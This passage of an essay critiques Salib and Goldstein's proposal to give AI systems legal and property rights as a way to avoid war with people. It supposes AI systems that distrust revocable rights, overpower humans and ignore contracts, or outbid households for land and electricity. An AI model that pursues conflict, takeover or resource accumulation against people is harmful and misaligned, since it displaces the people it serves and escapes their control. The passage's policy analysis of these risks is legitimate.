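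Rights that people can easily take back also do less to prevent a war. Salib and Goldstein answer the worry that granting rights too early would be irreversible by saying that people would probably override the rights if AI systems did something frightening. That may be true, but an AI could come to the same conclusion and trust the rights less.

A much stronger AI would not need to honour contracts with people. The Cherokee won their case in the Supreme Court, but federal soldiers still forced them off their land. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat people with almost no effort or losses and had nothing to gain from trading with them. Their proposal is meant to prevent war between rough equals, and it would offer little protection against displacement.

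Giving AI systems property rights could also make people more likely to lose resources through purchase. At present an AI can't own a farm or a power station, although its developer can. With property rights, AI systems could save what they earned and bid against households for land and electricity on their own behalf. Governments could limit how much farmland or power AI systems buy, but a strict limit would also reduce what those systems gained from keeping the peace.
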